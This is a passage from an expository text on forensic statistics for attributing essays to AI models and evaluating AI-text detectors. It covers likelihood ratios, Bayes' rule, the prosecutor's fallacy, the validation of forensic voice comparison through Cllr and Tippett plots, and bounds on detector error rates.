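Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, tested this objection with simulated sources whose true likelihood ratios they could calculate. The measured feature averaged 0 across the population. They compared a typical known source, which also averaged 0, with a less typical one, which averaged 2. Measurements had a standard deviation of 1 within each source, and the sources' averages had a standard deviation of 2. For a disputed item 2 above the known source's average, the true ratio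 is 0.45 for the typical source, which is evidence against it, and 1.5 for the less typical source, which is evidence in its favour. A score based only on distance is the same in both cases, so calibration can't distinguish them and gives both the same ratio. Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, concludes that examiners should not use methods that ignore typicality.

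Vergeer, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, replies that there is no single true likelihood ratio, because the value depends on the data, the statistical model and what counts as the evidence. He shows that a well-calibrated ratio from a similarity score still leads to better decisions on average than having no ratio. Methods that use the full measurements perform better but need more data, and also lose information when examiners select or combine features.

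Both arguments are correct. Vergeer's result is an average over many cases, so it doesn't protect a person whose case involves a very typical item. He accepts that similarity scores can be biased against such people and suggests adjusting the ratio when an examiner can identify the bias. In model attribution, a similarity score would tend to overstate the evidence against a model whose style many others share.

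Attribution to a model also avoids one of the practical obstacles. The best-performing method in Vergeer's ranking builds a statistical description of the suspected source, which requires many samples from it. He considers this virtually impossible in most casework because a suspect can't supply that many. Unless the provider has since withdrawn or changed M, an investigator can usually generate thousands of essays from it, so there is less reason to settle for a similarity score.

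### Forensic authorship and LambdaG

The closest precedent for text is forensic authorship analysis, which tests whether a particular person wrote a disputed document. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) introduced a method called LambdaG that takes both similarity and typicality into account. It works in four steps:

1. It replaces words that reveal the topic with their part of speech, so "the minister signed the treaty" becomes "the N V the N".
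2. It trains a simple model of word sequences on the suspect's known writing.
3. It trains other models, 30 by default, each on the same number of sentences drawn at random from other writers.
4. For each token in the disputed text, it takes the logarithm of the token's probability under the suspect's model divided by its probability under each of the other models. It averages these values over the other models and adds up the averages for the whole text.

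This resembles the comparison between models A and B, except that a sample of the population replaces B. A phrase that everyone uses adds almost nothing to the score, no matter how often the suspect uses it.

The total has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, but it greatly exaggerates the evidence. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, found many scores between 50 and 100 and one above 3,300. On their base-10 scale, a score of 50 would mean a likelihood ratio of 10^50. They suspect repetition is the cause. LambdaG counts each token as new evidence, but a writer who has used a construction once is likely to use it again. They mention the case of Jamie Starbuck, who used even more semicolons than his wife when he impersonated her in writing, and each extra semicolon would have raised the score.

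Logistic regression can bring the scores down to a realistic scale, but it needs pairs of texts by the same author and by different authors that resemble the texts in the case. For a threatening letter, there may be very few such texts. Barlow and colleagues therefore tested two corrections that need no calibration data. One divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens in the disputed text. The other multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once, which reduces the score more for repetitive texts. If a 900-token essay has a raw score of 60 and 45 of its tokens occur only once, the square root correction gives 60/30 = 2, a likelihood ratio of 10², or 100. The other correction gives 60 × 0.05 = 3, a ratio of 10³, or 1,000.

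Barlow and colleagues compared the methods on 15 collections of English texts, including emails, reviews and tweets. The correction for repetition did at least as well as logistic regression in 45 percent of the tests, and was within 5 percent of it in more than half of the rest. Logistic regression did best with long texts, but when it had only 40 or 60 training comparisons it sometimes produced ratios that were worse than no evidence. The type of text mattered more than the choice of correction. Logistic regression had a Cllr of 0.22 for chat logs and 0.89 for academic papers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative. Barlow and colleagues can't yet explain mathematically why their corrections work, and they still advise validating them for each case.

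All these tests involved human authors. An investigator could apply the same calculation to a language model, and would have far more known writing to train on. But LambdaG assumes that no two people have the same grammar, while copies of an open-weight model share one and distilled models may have nearly the same one. The method's results for people therefore don't show how well it would separate related models.

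### Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio is not the probability that M wrote the text. That probability also depends on how likely M was to be the source before anyone examined the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999.

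Suppose a method detects 90 percent of model M's texts and wrongly attributes 1 percent of other texts to M. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. If M wrote 1 in 1,000 of the texts that an investigator tests, then 100,000 texts include 100 by M, and the method detects 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other texts. Only 90 of the 1,089 positive results, about 8 percent, are correct.

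| Share of tested texts that M wrote | Probability that M wrote a flagged text |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The method and its error rates are the same in every row. The rule also explains why Fable 5.2 was right only 51 percent of the time when it answered "Anthropic". That answer had a likelihood ratio of 7.7 against all the other texts in the test, but the prior odds were only 299 to 2,243.

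### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. A professor commits it by reasoning that because the method flags only 1 percent of texts that M didn't write, there is a 1 percent chance that M didn't write this flagged text. If M wrote 1 in 1,000 of the texts tested, the chance that M didn't write it is 92 percent.

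The best-known example is the British case of Sally Clark, whom prosecutors accused of murdering her two babies. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) recounts that an expert put the chance of two natural cot deaths in one family at 1 in 73 million. He got that figure by squaring the chance of a single cot death, which assumes the two deaths were independent. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, because two murders in one family are also very rare.

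Cuellar also describes a US murder case, with its details disguised, in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's garden that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. About 5 million consistent pulls existed in the state. To calculate a likelihood ratio, Cuellar had to guess how many pulls of other kinds existed, and chose 500 million, which gave a ratio of 101. But if the pull was equally likely beforehand to be any of the 505 million, the posterior odds that it came from the jacket are about 1 in 5 million. Cuellar defines the fallacy as mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. The two are equal only if the prior odds were even.

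This example can also mislead in the other direction, because prior odds of 1 in 505 million ignore everything else that connected the defendant with the victim. Similarly, a low base rate across a university is the wrong prior for a student whose document history shows 600 words pasted in at once.

### Who should supply the prior

Morrison and Enzinger argue that the judge or jury should supply the prior, because they hear all the evidence. An examiner who sets the prior has to consider other evidence in the case, which may bias the analysis and lead the court to count that evidence twice. In a university case, the disciplinary panel would set the prior, and it should ask how the essay came to be tested. If the university scans every essay, the prior is the share of all essays that M writes. If a professor submitted this essay because of suspicious references, the prior is higher. But if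 the professor was suspicious because the prose sounded like Claude, the panel should not count the style in both the prior and the detector's result.

The prior is often hard to quantify. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, sees serious problems with trying to do so and doesn't think a Bayesian analysis of a whole case is feasible. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, answer that a lack of frequency data is no obstacle, because a probability can express what the decision-maker knows. A panel that can't agree on a prior can still work out how high it would have to be for the evidence to be convincing. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a posterior of 95 percent requires a prior of about 17 percent.

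The decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the standard formula, which Negroni and colleagues set out, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the prior odds against the accusation multiplied by how many times worse a false accusation is than a missed case. If the panel considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed case, and the prior odds against M are 9 to 1, the ratio must exceed 90. The detector's maker can't choose that threshold for the panel, because it depends on the panel's values and the facts of the case.

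### Combining several results

If two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied, so two detectors with ratios of 90 each would give a combined ratio of 8,100. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures this for an open model from Pangram and a version of Binoculars. On 1.77 million human-written pages, both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But on AI text, a page that one detector missed was more likely to be missed by the other (correlation 0.27 on one collection). The study left out a newer Pangram detector because adding it would have counted the same evidence twice.

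The danger is greater when the question is which model wrote a text. The three best detectors in the test by Desai and colleagues all mistook Kimi K3 for Claude. If Kimi K3 is a realistic alternative, their agreement on "Claude" is therefore hardly stronger evidence than one detector's answer. To combine their answers, an investigator should run all three on the same test texts and count how often each combination occurs for each source.

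### What "98% AI" means

Schnell lists several things a detector's "98% AI" could mean, including a model score rescaled to look like a probability, a percentile, the share of sentences that look AI-written, and the probability that AI wrote the text. Most readers assume the last, but a percentage is a posterior probability only if someone has combined a likelihood ratio with a prior.

Suppose the developer did calibrate the detector, using a test collection that was half AI text, so that 98 percent of texts with a score of 98 percent were AI-written. For a text with that score, the posterior odds are 49 to 1 and the prior odds are even, so the likelihood ratio is 49. In a class where AI wrote 1 percent of the essays, the same result gives a probability of 33 percent. A reader who doesn't know the prior can't do this conversion. Converting the score to log-odds doesn't solve the problem,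 because, as Negroni and colleagues point out, the usual formula for turning a score between 0 and 1 into log-odds does not by itself produce a valid log-likelihood ratio.

From a classifier with a fixed list, "98% Claude" may mean only that Claude fits much better than the other models on the list.

### Numbers, words or posteriors

Forensic statisticians mostly agree that experts should use likelihood ratios but disagree about how to present them. Many examiners don't use them. Morrison and Enzinger cite a 2016 INTERPOL survey of 44 police agencies in which half reported the results of voice comparisons as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, and only ten gave numerical likelihood ratios. An identification amounts to a posterior probability of 100 percent, which no examiner can justify.

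Some guidelines recommend presenting likelihood ratios in words, with or instead of numbers. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scale derived from a European guideline, on which a ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support", 10 to 100 is "moderate support" and 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong support". On this scale, Fable 5.2's answer about the 600-word essay would be moderate support in one of the two student populations above and weak support in the other. The words are easy to read but imprecise. Negroni and colleagues also cite the European guideline but call ratios from 1,000 to 10,000 "moderately strong" support.

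Numbers can also mislead, particularly when an expert assigns them by judgement. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often certain features occur were wrong by an average of 20 percentage points. Lund, a researcher at NIST, warns that two experts can both reason correctly and still reach very different ratios, according to Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*. Cuellar reports that Lund and his colleague Iyer would rather have experts give jurors the information to form their own ratio than have jurors adopt the expert's. For a model attribution, that information would include the test results for each alternative source, so that a panel could see how much the ratio depends on the results for Kimi K3.

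Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical ratios to laypeople, and concluded that the research doesn't settle which format people understand best. None of the studies tested a likelihood ratio put fully into words, such as "the detector's answer is much more probable if Claude wrote the essay than if another model did". A panel wants a posterior probability, but an expert can give one only by choosing a prior for the panel. A numerical likelihood ratio stated with its hypotheses and population is harder to read, but other experts can check it: "Fable 5.2 is about 54 times as likely to answer 'Anthropic' if Claude wrote the essay as if another model that students here use did."

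## How forensic speaker comparison is validated

Other experts must run the same method on material whose source they know to check a likelihood ratio. Forensic speaker comparison (also called voice comparison) assesses whether two recordings contain the same person's voice, and its specialists have agreed on a procedure for these checks. An earlier method, the "voiceprint", had reached the courts without adequate testing.

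### Voiceprints

A spectrogram is a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta proposed in *Nature* that examiners could identify people by comparing spectrograms of the same words, and called the pictures voiceprints. Morrison and Enzinger explain that the comparison with fingerprints this name suggests is misleading, because a fingerprint records a stable part of the body, while a spectrogram varies with how a person happens to speak and with the recording equipment.

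Some advocates claimed near-perfect accuracy. Kersta's test was easy because the true speaker was always among the candidates (a closed set), and the examiners could keep comparing until they found the best match. Kersta also had a financial interest in the method because he trained examiners and sold spectrographs.

The controversy led the US Justice Department to fund a much larger study by Oscar Tosi, part of the work behind the Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*. Over about 35,000 trials, including open-set trials, the rate of wrong identifications ranged from 0.5 percent under the easiest conditions to 6 percent under the hardest. Meanwhile, *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms* (1970), written by members of the Acoustical Society of America, had reviewed the evidence and discussed what validating such a method would require.

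The US National Research Council's *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* (1979) concluded that error rates vary widely from case to case, depending on the voices, the recording conditions, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knows about the case. The existing estimates covered only a few of the combinations that occur in real cases, so courts and legislatures had no adequate general basis for judging the method's reliability. Tosi's 6 percent figure could be correct for his trials but of little use to a court assessing a call from a noisy bar.

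The FBI then stopped using spectrograms in court but kept using them in investigations until 2011, according to *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017). In the 2016 INTERPOL survey, 21 of the 44 police agencies with speaker-recognition capabilities still used spectrograms.

### The 2021 consensus

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger et al., 2021) sets out how to decide whether a system is good enough to use in a particular case. Twelve researchers, practitioners and legal specialists met for two days in 2019, then revised the text over the following year. The paper has 13 authors and seven supporters, including Vergeer, who disagrees with Morrison about similarity scores. Its recommendations cover only systems that use measurements and statistical models to produce numerical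 likelihood ratios.

The practitioner first states two hypotheses that can't both be true. Usually these are that the same person is speaking on both recordings, and that two different people from the relevant population are. The relevant population might be all adult male speakers of a language or just one other suspect, and the practitioner should tell the court which population they chose.

The next step is to describe the conditions of both recordings. The questioned recording is often a phone call and the known one a police interview. The speaker may be whispering, upset, ill or disguising their voice. The recording may contain traffic noise or an echo, and a phone network or compressed file format may have distorted it. The length of the speech also matters. So does the time between the recordings, because a person's voice varies more over several years than over a week.

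The practitioner then collects test recordings that reproduce those casework conditions, including the mismatch. In every test pair, one recording should resemble the questioned recording and the other should resemble the known recording. If the real comparison is between a phone call and an interview, testing the system on pairs of interviews would probably overstate how well it performs on that comparison.

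The practitioner uses some of the recordings for calibration, the system's final stage, which converts its scores into likelihood ratios. The test speakers must not appear in any of the training data, including the calibration data, or the results will be too optimistic. If recordings are scarce, the practitioner can use the same ones for both calibration and testing through cross-validation. For each pair of speakers, they refit the calibration without any recordings of either speaker, then use it to calibrate that pair's score.

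In the test, the system receives unlabeled pairs of recordings, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers. It should give high likelihood ratios to the same-speaker pairs and low ratios to the others.

Someone still has to judge whether the test recordings are similar enough to those in the case. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They recommend that the practitioner say so in court and describe the data in enough detail for another expert to challenge it. They argue that bias has less influence on a judgement made this early than on a direct judgement about whether two voices match.

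A laboratory can also validate its system in advance for conditions it expects to meet often. If no existing validation fits a new case and the practitioner can't get suitable recordings, they should not compare the voices in that case.

### Measuring misleading evidence with Cllr

The practitioner summarises the test in a single number, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

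Each pair adds a cost that is close to zero if its ratio points strongly in the right direction and large if it points strongly in the wrong one. Suppose a test has only four pairs:

| True source of the pair | Likelihood ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 0.014 |
| Same | 10 | 0.138 |
| Different | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Different | 5 | 2.585 |

The average penalty is 0.076 for the same-source pairs and 1.300 for the different-source pairs, so Cllr is half their sum, or about 0.69. The ratio of 5, which wrongly favours a common source, accounts for 94 percent of the total penalty. If that ratio had been 0.2, Cllr would have been 0.11. If it had been 500, Cllr would have been 2.28, although the system would still have been right about three of the four pairs. A single infinite ratio for a different-source pair makes Cllr infinite.

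A system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores log₂ 2, or 1, on every pair, so its Cllr is also 1. Morrison and colleagues conclude that 1 is the only logically justified pass mark, since a system that scores below 1 provides some useful information. A well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.9 will mostly report ratios close to 1, which are weak evidence, but a court shouldn't ignore evidence merely because it is weak, since several independent pieces can be strong together. This reasoning is sound, but it means that a system can pass validation and still provide mostly weak evidence. A disciplinary panel that hears only that a method is "validated" could easily assume that its evidence is strong.

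The formula also works for a method that only names a lab. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2's answer "Anthropic" had a likelihood ratio of 7.7 in favour of Anthropic, and any other answer had a ratio of about 1/130. These ratios give a Cllr of 0.32 on the test's 2,542 texts, which is optimistic because the ratios come from those same texts. If Kimi K3 were the only realistic alternative to Claude, and Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for everything Kimi K3 wrote, Cllr would rise to 1.67. The method would then fail for this relevant population, although it would pass for the one in the general test, and a panel that relied on the general test's ratios would be worse off than with no evidence.

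### Reading a Tippett plot

Cllr is an average, so it can hide a consistent bias. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend presenting it with a Tippett plot, which shows every likelihood ratio from the test. The horizontal axis shows the ratio on a logarithmic scale. The curve rising to the right shows the share of same-source pairs at or below each ratio, and the curve rising to the left shows the share of different-source pairs at or above it.

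The table gives five points on each curve for the invented detector in the previous section, whose scores averaged 70 for M's essays and 40 for other essays.

| Likelihood ratio | M's essays at or below this ratio | Other essays at or above this ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 23% | 1% |
| 100 | 51% | 0.1% |

At a ratio of 1, each curve shows how often the evidence supports the wrong conclusion. Here that is 7 percent of the time for both groups, so the curves cross at 1. If every ratio were ten times too high, they would cross at 10 instead, and the evidence would appear to favour M for 23 percent of the other essays. A crossing point far from 1 therefore suggests poor calibration.

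Overstated evidence can be harder to see. If the detector reported the square of each ratio, the curves would still cross at 1, but they would be shallower, which can look like better performance. The problem would show at the far end of the plot, where about 0.4 percent of the other essays would have a reported ratio of at least 1,000, compared with at most 0.1 percent for a well-calibrated system.

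The plot also helps check the result in the actual case. If the test produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 and the case produces 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, such as test recordings that don't represent the speaker's population. They consider the validation to support a value within the range or just beyond it.

If Cllr is above 1 or the plot shows bias, the practitioner can add or improve the calibration stage and test again. In an example with artificial data, calibration lowered a system's Cllr from 1.07 to 0.70 without changing its measurements. If the results are still poorly calibrated, the practitioner should not go on to the recordings in the case.

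### Ten systems on one case

Between 2016 and 2019, several laboratories tested their systems on the same recordings in an exercise called forensic_eval_01. The recordings reproduced the conditions of a real case with male speakers of Australian English. The questioned recordings imitated a 46-second landline call saved in a compressed format, with people talking in the background. The known recordings imitated a 126-second interview in an echoing room with ventilation noise. Each speaker's sessions were about a week or more apart.

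The participants could adapt their systems with recordings from 105 speakers. The test used recordings from 61 other speakers, which formed 111 same-speaker pairs and 6,720 different-speaker pairs. *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) summarises the results for the best version of each of ten systems. Cllr ranged from 0.208 to 0.593, so all ten provided useful information under these conditions. Newer systems and systems adapted to the conditions of the case generally did better.

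The table shows five of the ten. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs.

| System | Cllr | Part of Cllr due to miscalibration | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.198 | 12.6% |
| Batvox 4.1 | 0.365 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| VOCALISE 2017B | 0.267 | 0.029 | 7.0% |
| Nuance 11.1 | 0.255 | 0.130 | 3.1% |
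| Phonexia BETA4 | 0.208 | 0.110 | 2.2% |

Nuance 11.1 separated speakers much better than VOCALISE 2017B, with less than half the equal error rate, but their Cllr values were nearly the same because Nuance's likelihood ratios were poorly calibrated. Even for Phonexia BETA4, the best of the ten systems, miscalibration accounted for more than half of its Cllr. Morrison and Enzinger report that the calibration steps built into Batvox 3.1 and the Phonexia systems caused miscalibration. Error rates alone would not have revealed these calibration problems.

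These results apply to one case. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) shows how much they can change in another. The E3 system also had a Cllr of 0.208 on the forensic_eval_01 recordings. The researchers then prepared it for a case involving women's phone calls to call centres, and tested it first on men's voices under the same conditions. On these cleaner recordings, with 45 seconds of speech, the same system had a Cllr between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on the type of audio compression.

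Weber and colleagues tested the system on men's voices first, so that they could still modify it before seeing the final test data. It needed no changes, and they then tested it on 108 women. Cllr was between 0.37 and 0.46 with five seconds of speech and about 0.1 with two minutes. The test supported likelihood ratios in the hundreds with five seconds of speech, and in the thousands in favour of the same speaker with 30 seconds or more. The system did better on men than on women, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from its training, the larger number of women in the test or a real difference between the voices.

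To guard against bias, one person marked the relevant speech in the questioned recordings and another marked it in the known recordings, so neither could form an opinion about whether the voices matched. A third person checked both sets but waited two months between them.

### Can the procedure apply to human experts?

Many voice comparisons rely on auditory-acoustic analysis, in which an expert listens to both recordings, measures features such as pitch and vowel sounds, and forms an overall judgement. In *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison by a human expert?*, Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) propose testing the expert's competence, because they argue that the 2021 procedure can't simply be transferred to this analysis. The expert chooses which features to examine and how to measure and weigh them in each case, so the method can't be tested separately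 from the expert. Validating each feature on its own would be an enormous task, and many features have no true value to compare the expert's measurement with.

They tried this on Kirchhübel, whose company does such casework. Brown picked nine pairs of recordings from a database that Kirchhübel didn't know, and a panel of three chose the most suitable pair. Kirchhübel found "moderately strong support" for a single speaker. Foulkes, who analysed the recordings without knowing the answer, found "moderate support". Both recordings were of the same speaker. The exercise cost about 5 percent of the company's annual turnover.

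Morrison objected in *A single test pair does not a method validation make* (2023). According to the three researchers' rejoinder, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, he suggested that a practical validation might need pairs of recordings from the upper tens to lower hundreds of speakers. He thought the 2021 consensus could cover other methods with minor changes in wording. He recommended replacing auditory-acoustic analysis with human-supervised software, because testing human experts on that many speakers would be difficult.

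In their rejoinder, Kirchhübel and her co-authors calculate that, at ten hours per comparison, 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs would take an expert 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, and a new type of case could require another round. They add that many recordings are too poor for software, so relying on it alone would leave many cases without any analysis. They also say that Morrison misrepresented their proposal, and that the single pair was an example of one exercise in a portfolio that an expert would build over a career, with different accents, recording types and tasks.

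Morrison is right about the evidence from that one pair. Someone guessing would have had an even chance of being right, and because the speaker was the same on both recordings, the exercise couldn't test whether Kirchhübel ever attributes a stranger's voice to a suspect. The review by Foulkes gives some assurance that another expert would work similarly, but two experts can make the same mistake. The rejoinder makes a good case that a small company can't afford full validation, but that doesn't tell us any more about the expert's error rate. Long experience doesn't establish accuracy either, since hair examiners with long careers also made errors.

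A portfolio could eventually provide an error rate if experts recorded every result, including the wrong ones. The most promising exercise is blind grouping, in which a colleague cuts recordings of several similar speakers into pieces and the expert sorts them by speaker without knowing how many there are. This yields many judgements for much less work than a series of full comparisons. *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice*, by Van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld, describes combining software with human experts in casework.

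ISO 21043 is an international standard that sets requirements for forensic science in general, whereas the 2021 consensus makes recommendations for one field. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. The standard applies to human judgement as well as software, and covers the whole process from recovering and storing an item to reporting a conclusion. For a disputed essay, that would include preserving the original file and its editing history before anyone runs the text through a detector. Each field still needs its own validation tests, because a general standard cannot specify what a representative set of voices or essays would be.

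### Translating the procedure to AI models

Most of the steps have a direct equivalent in model attribution, with a model version in place of a speaker.

| Step | Voice | Model M and a disputed text |
|---|---|---|
| Define the hypotheses | The same speaker or different speakers | M or another source, with M defined as a provider, family, version or set of weights |
| Choose the population | People who could have been speaking | Models and people that could have produced the text |
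| Match the conditions | Phone line, noise, speaking style, length, time gap | Prompt, genre, length, language, editing, sampling settings, date |
| Calibrate | Separate speakers | New texts from M, and other sources that the test won't use |
| Test | Same-speaker and different-speaker pairs | Texts by M and by other sources, each compared with M |
| Report and decide | Cllr, Tippett plot, description of the data | The same, with results for each important alternative |

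Conditions can differ between the known and disputed material here too. An investigator's samples of M usually come straight from the model with a simple prompt. A student may have supplied lecture notes, asked for a less formal style, deleted two paragraphs and corrected the references. The disputed essays in the test should therefore be ones that students have prompted and edited in similar ways, while the known samples can stay as generated. If a detector has a Cllr of 0.2 on unedited essays, its Cllr on edited ones could still be 0.3 or 1.3.

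Keeping speakers separate is harder when the speakers are models. If Kimi K2.6 is in the calibration data and Kimi K3 is in the test, the test covers a new version of a familiar source. To estimate how the method would handle a model from an unfamiliar lab, the investigator should leave all of that lab's models out of training and calibration, along with any models that other companies distilled from them. M itself has to be in the training data, so the investigator can only keep its prompts and texts separate.

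Some of the validation work is much easier for AI-generated text than for voices. Whoever generates an essay knows which model wrote it, whereas Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes point out that even a guilty plea doesn't prove who was speaking on a recording. An investigator can also generate essays on the same assignment at several lengths and temperatures in an afternoon, while speakers in the speech databases had to return a week or more later for another session.

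Testing people is also easier. Suppose a professor claims to recognise Claude's prose on sight. Reading 200 essays at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, compared with the 2,000 hours in the rejoinder, so lack of time is a much weaker excuse for leaving the claim untested. The test would need to include essays by other models and by students, and the professor must not know how many of each there are.

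Getting a representative population is harder. Desai and colleagues tested 34 models from 11 labs, many of them closely related, whereas forensic_eval_01 included 61 unrelated speakers. A model's style is also less constrained than a voice. People can disguise their voices to some extent, but a user can ask a model to write in the style of a tabloid, a legal brief or another chatbot, and a test with ordinary prompts provides little evidence about how well attribution works on such texts.

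A validation also goes out of date faster for AI text than for speech. Weber and colleagues could use an existing database of Australian English because the way a population speaks changes slowly, but a university may need to repeat its test whenever a popular new model comes out. The university also needs essays by its own students, including second-language writers. Some of these essays must be recent enough to match current assignments but reliably free of AI text. Supervised writing sessions can provide them, though an essay written in an exam room differs somewhat from one written at home over a week.

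The prompt is often the hardest condition to match, because the student may deny using one. An investigator can test several plausible prompts and report how much the likelihood ratio varies. If M is no longer available and nobody kept suitable samples of its writing, then under the rule for voices the investigator should not make the comparison.

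## Measuring error rates

A method with a high error rate can get through a small validation test without making any errors. The error count also depends on how varied the test texts were, who chose the threshold and when, and how the tester handled answers such as "uncertain".

### What a clean test proves

If a method's false positive rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors on n independent texts is (1 − p)^n. A method that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of a clean result on 100 texts and a 5 percent chance on 300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

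p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the false positive rate could therefore still be as high as 1 percent. Even if the method recognised every text by model M, the likelihood ratio at that bound would be 1/0.01, so 300 clean tests can't support a ratio much above 100. Supporting a ratio of 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tests. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

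The interval given earlier for two watermark detectors extends to 1.6 percent after 237 tests without an error. This is slightly higher than 3/n because the interval is two-sided, with only 2.5 percent at each end.

Researchers often report the number of false positives they observed as if it were the true rate. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts from a public benchmark and reported a "zero false positive rate" for both, but a sample of that size only supports a rate below 1.5 percent. The same correction applies to Fable 5.2, which answered "Anthropic" for none of the 674 texts by OpenAI's and Google's models. The upper bound on its false positive rate for those texts is 0.44 percent, so an answer of "Anthropic" supports a likelihood ratio of about 220 against those two labs, and only if the 674 texts were independent.

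### Tests that repeat each other

An investigator can generate 300 essays in an afternoon by giving ten prompts to a model 30 times each. If one prompt leads the model to write in a way that resembles M, the method may misattribute most of the 30 essays from that prompt, so they don't count as 30 separate tests. With m essays per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the errors on essays from the same prompt, the effective number of tests is

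n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test of 300 essays, with 30 from each of ten prompts, can find no errors and still leave a high upper bound on the error rate. If results for essays from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 essays give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 6.8 percent. If essays from the same prompt always got the same result, there would be only ten independent tests and the bound would be 26 percent. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no errors, so it is safer to use 300 different prompts once each.

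Human texts have the same problem when several come from one writer. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages, five from each of 99 writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. The upper bound on their false positive rate is 0.6 percent if the passages are independent, but 3 percent if a detector always treats a writer's five passages alike. Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent.

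### Thresholds, accuracy and AUC

A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can fit it to those texts, which makes the error rates look better than they would on new ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The study tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of each. Every detector was first given the threshold that worked best on each genre of the test data. For the commercial detector Originality.ai, this was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. With these thresholds, it missed at most 4.4 percent of the texts by Claude Opus 4 in any genre. With one threshold for all genres, it missed between 30 and 42 percent, depending on the threshold. A customer who didn't know the best threshold for each genre would get a miss rate closer to the higher figures.

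Jabarian and Imas also recommend that an institution set a cap on false positives and adjust the threshold until the detector meets it. This is sensible, but a detector that meets the cap on the texts used to set the threshold may not meet it on others. Their strictest cap was 1 in 10,000. With 1,992 human passages, a detector could meet that cap only by producing no false positives. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, that result would only support a claim that the rate is below about 15 in 10,000. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of texts and measure the errors on another.

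Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose detector X scores 2 percent of human texts above every AI text and the rest below every AI text, while detector Y scores 2 percent of AI texts below every human text and the rest above every human text. Both have an AUC of 0.98, and both can reach 99 percent accuracy on an even mix of human and AI texts. But if a university allows at most 1 percent false positives, detector Y catches 98 percent of AI texts and detector X catches none.

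A detector with high average accuracy can still have a high false positive rate. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai was 96 percent accurate on Arabic articles, with a false positive rate of 8 percent. Even if it detected every AI-generated article, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 12.5. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold a detector uses. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram separated the rewritten abstracts from the originals with an AUC of 0.98, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 36 percent of the rewritten ones.

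### "Inconclusive" in the firearms studies

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, and they may answer "inconclusive". Whether that answer counts as an error greatly affects the published error rates.

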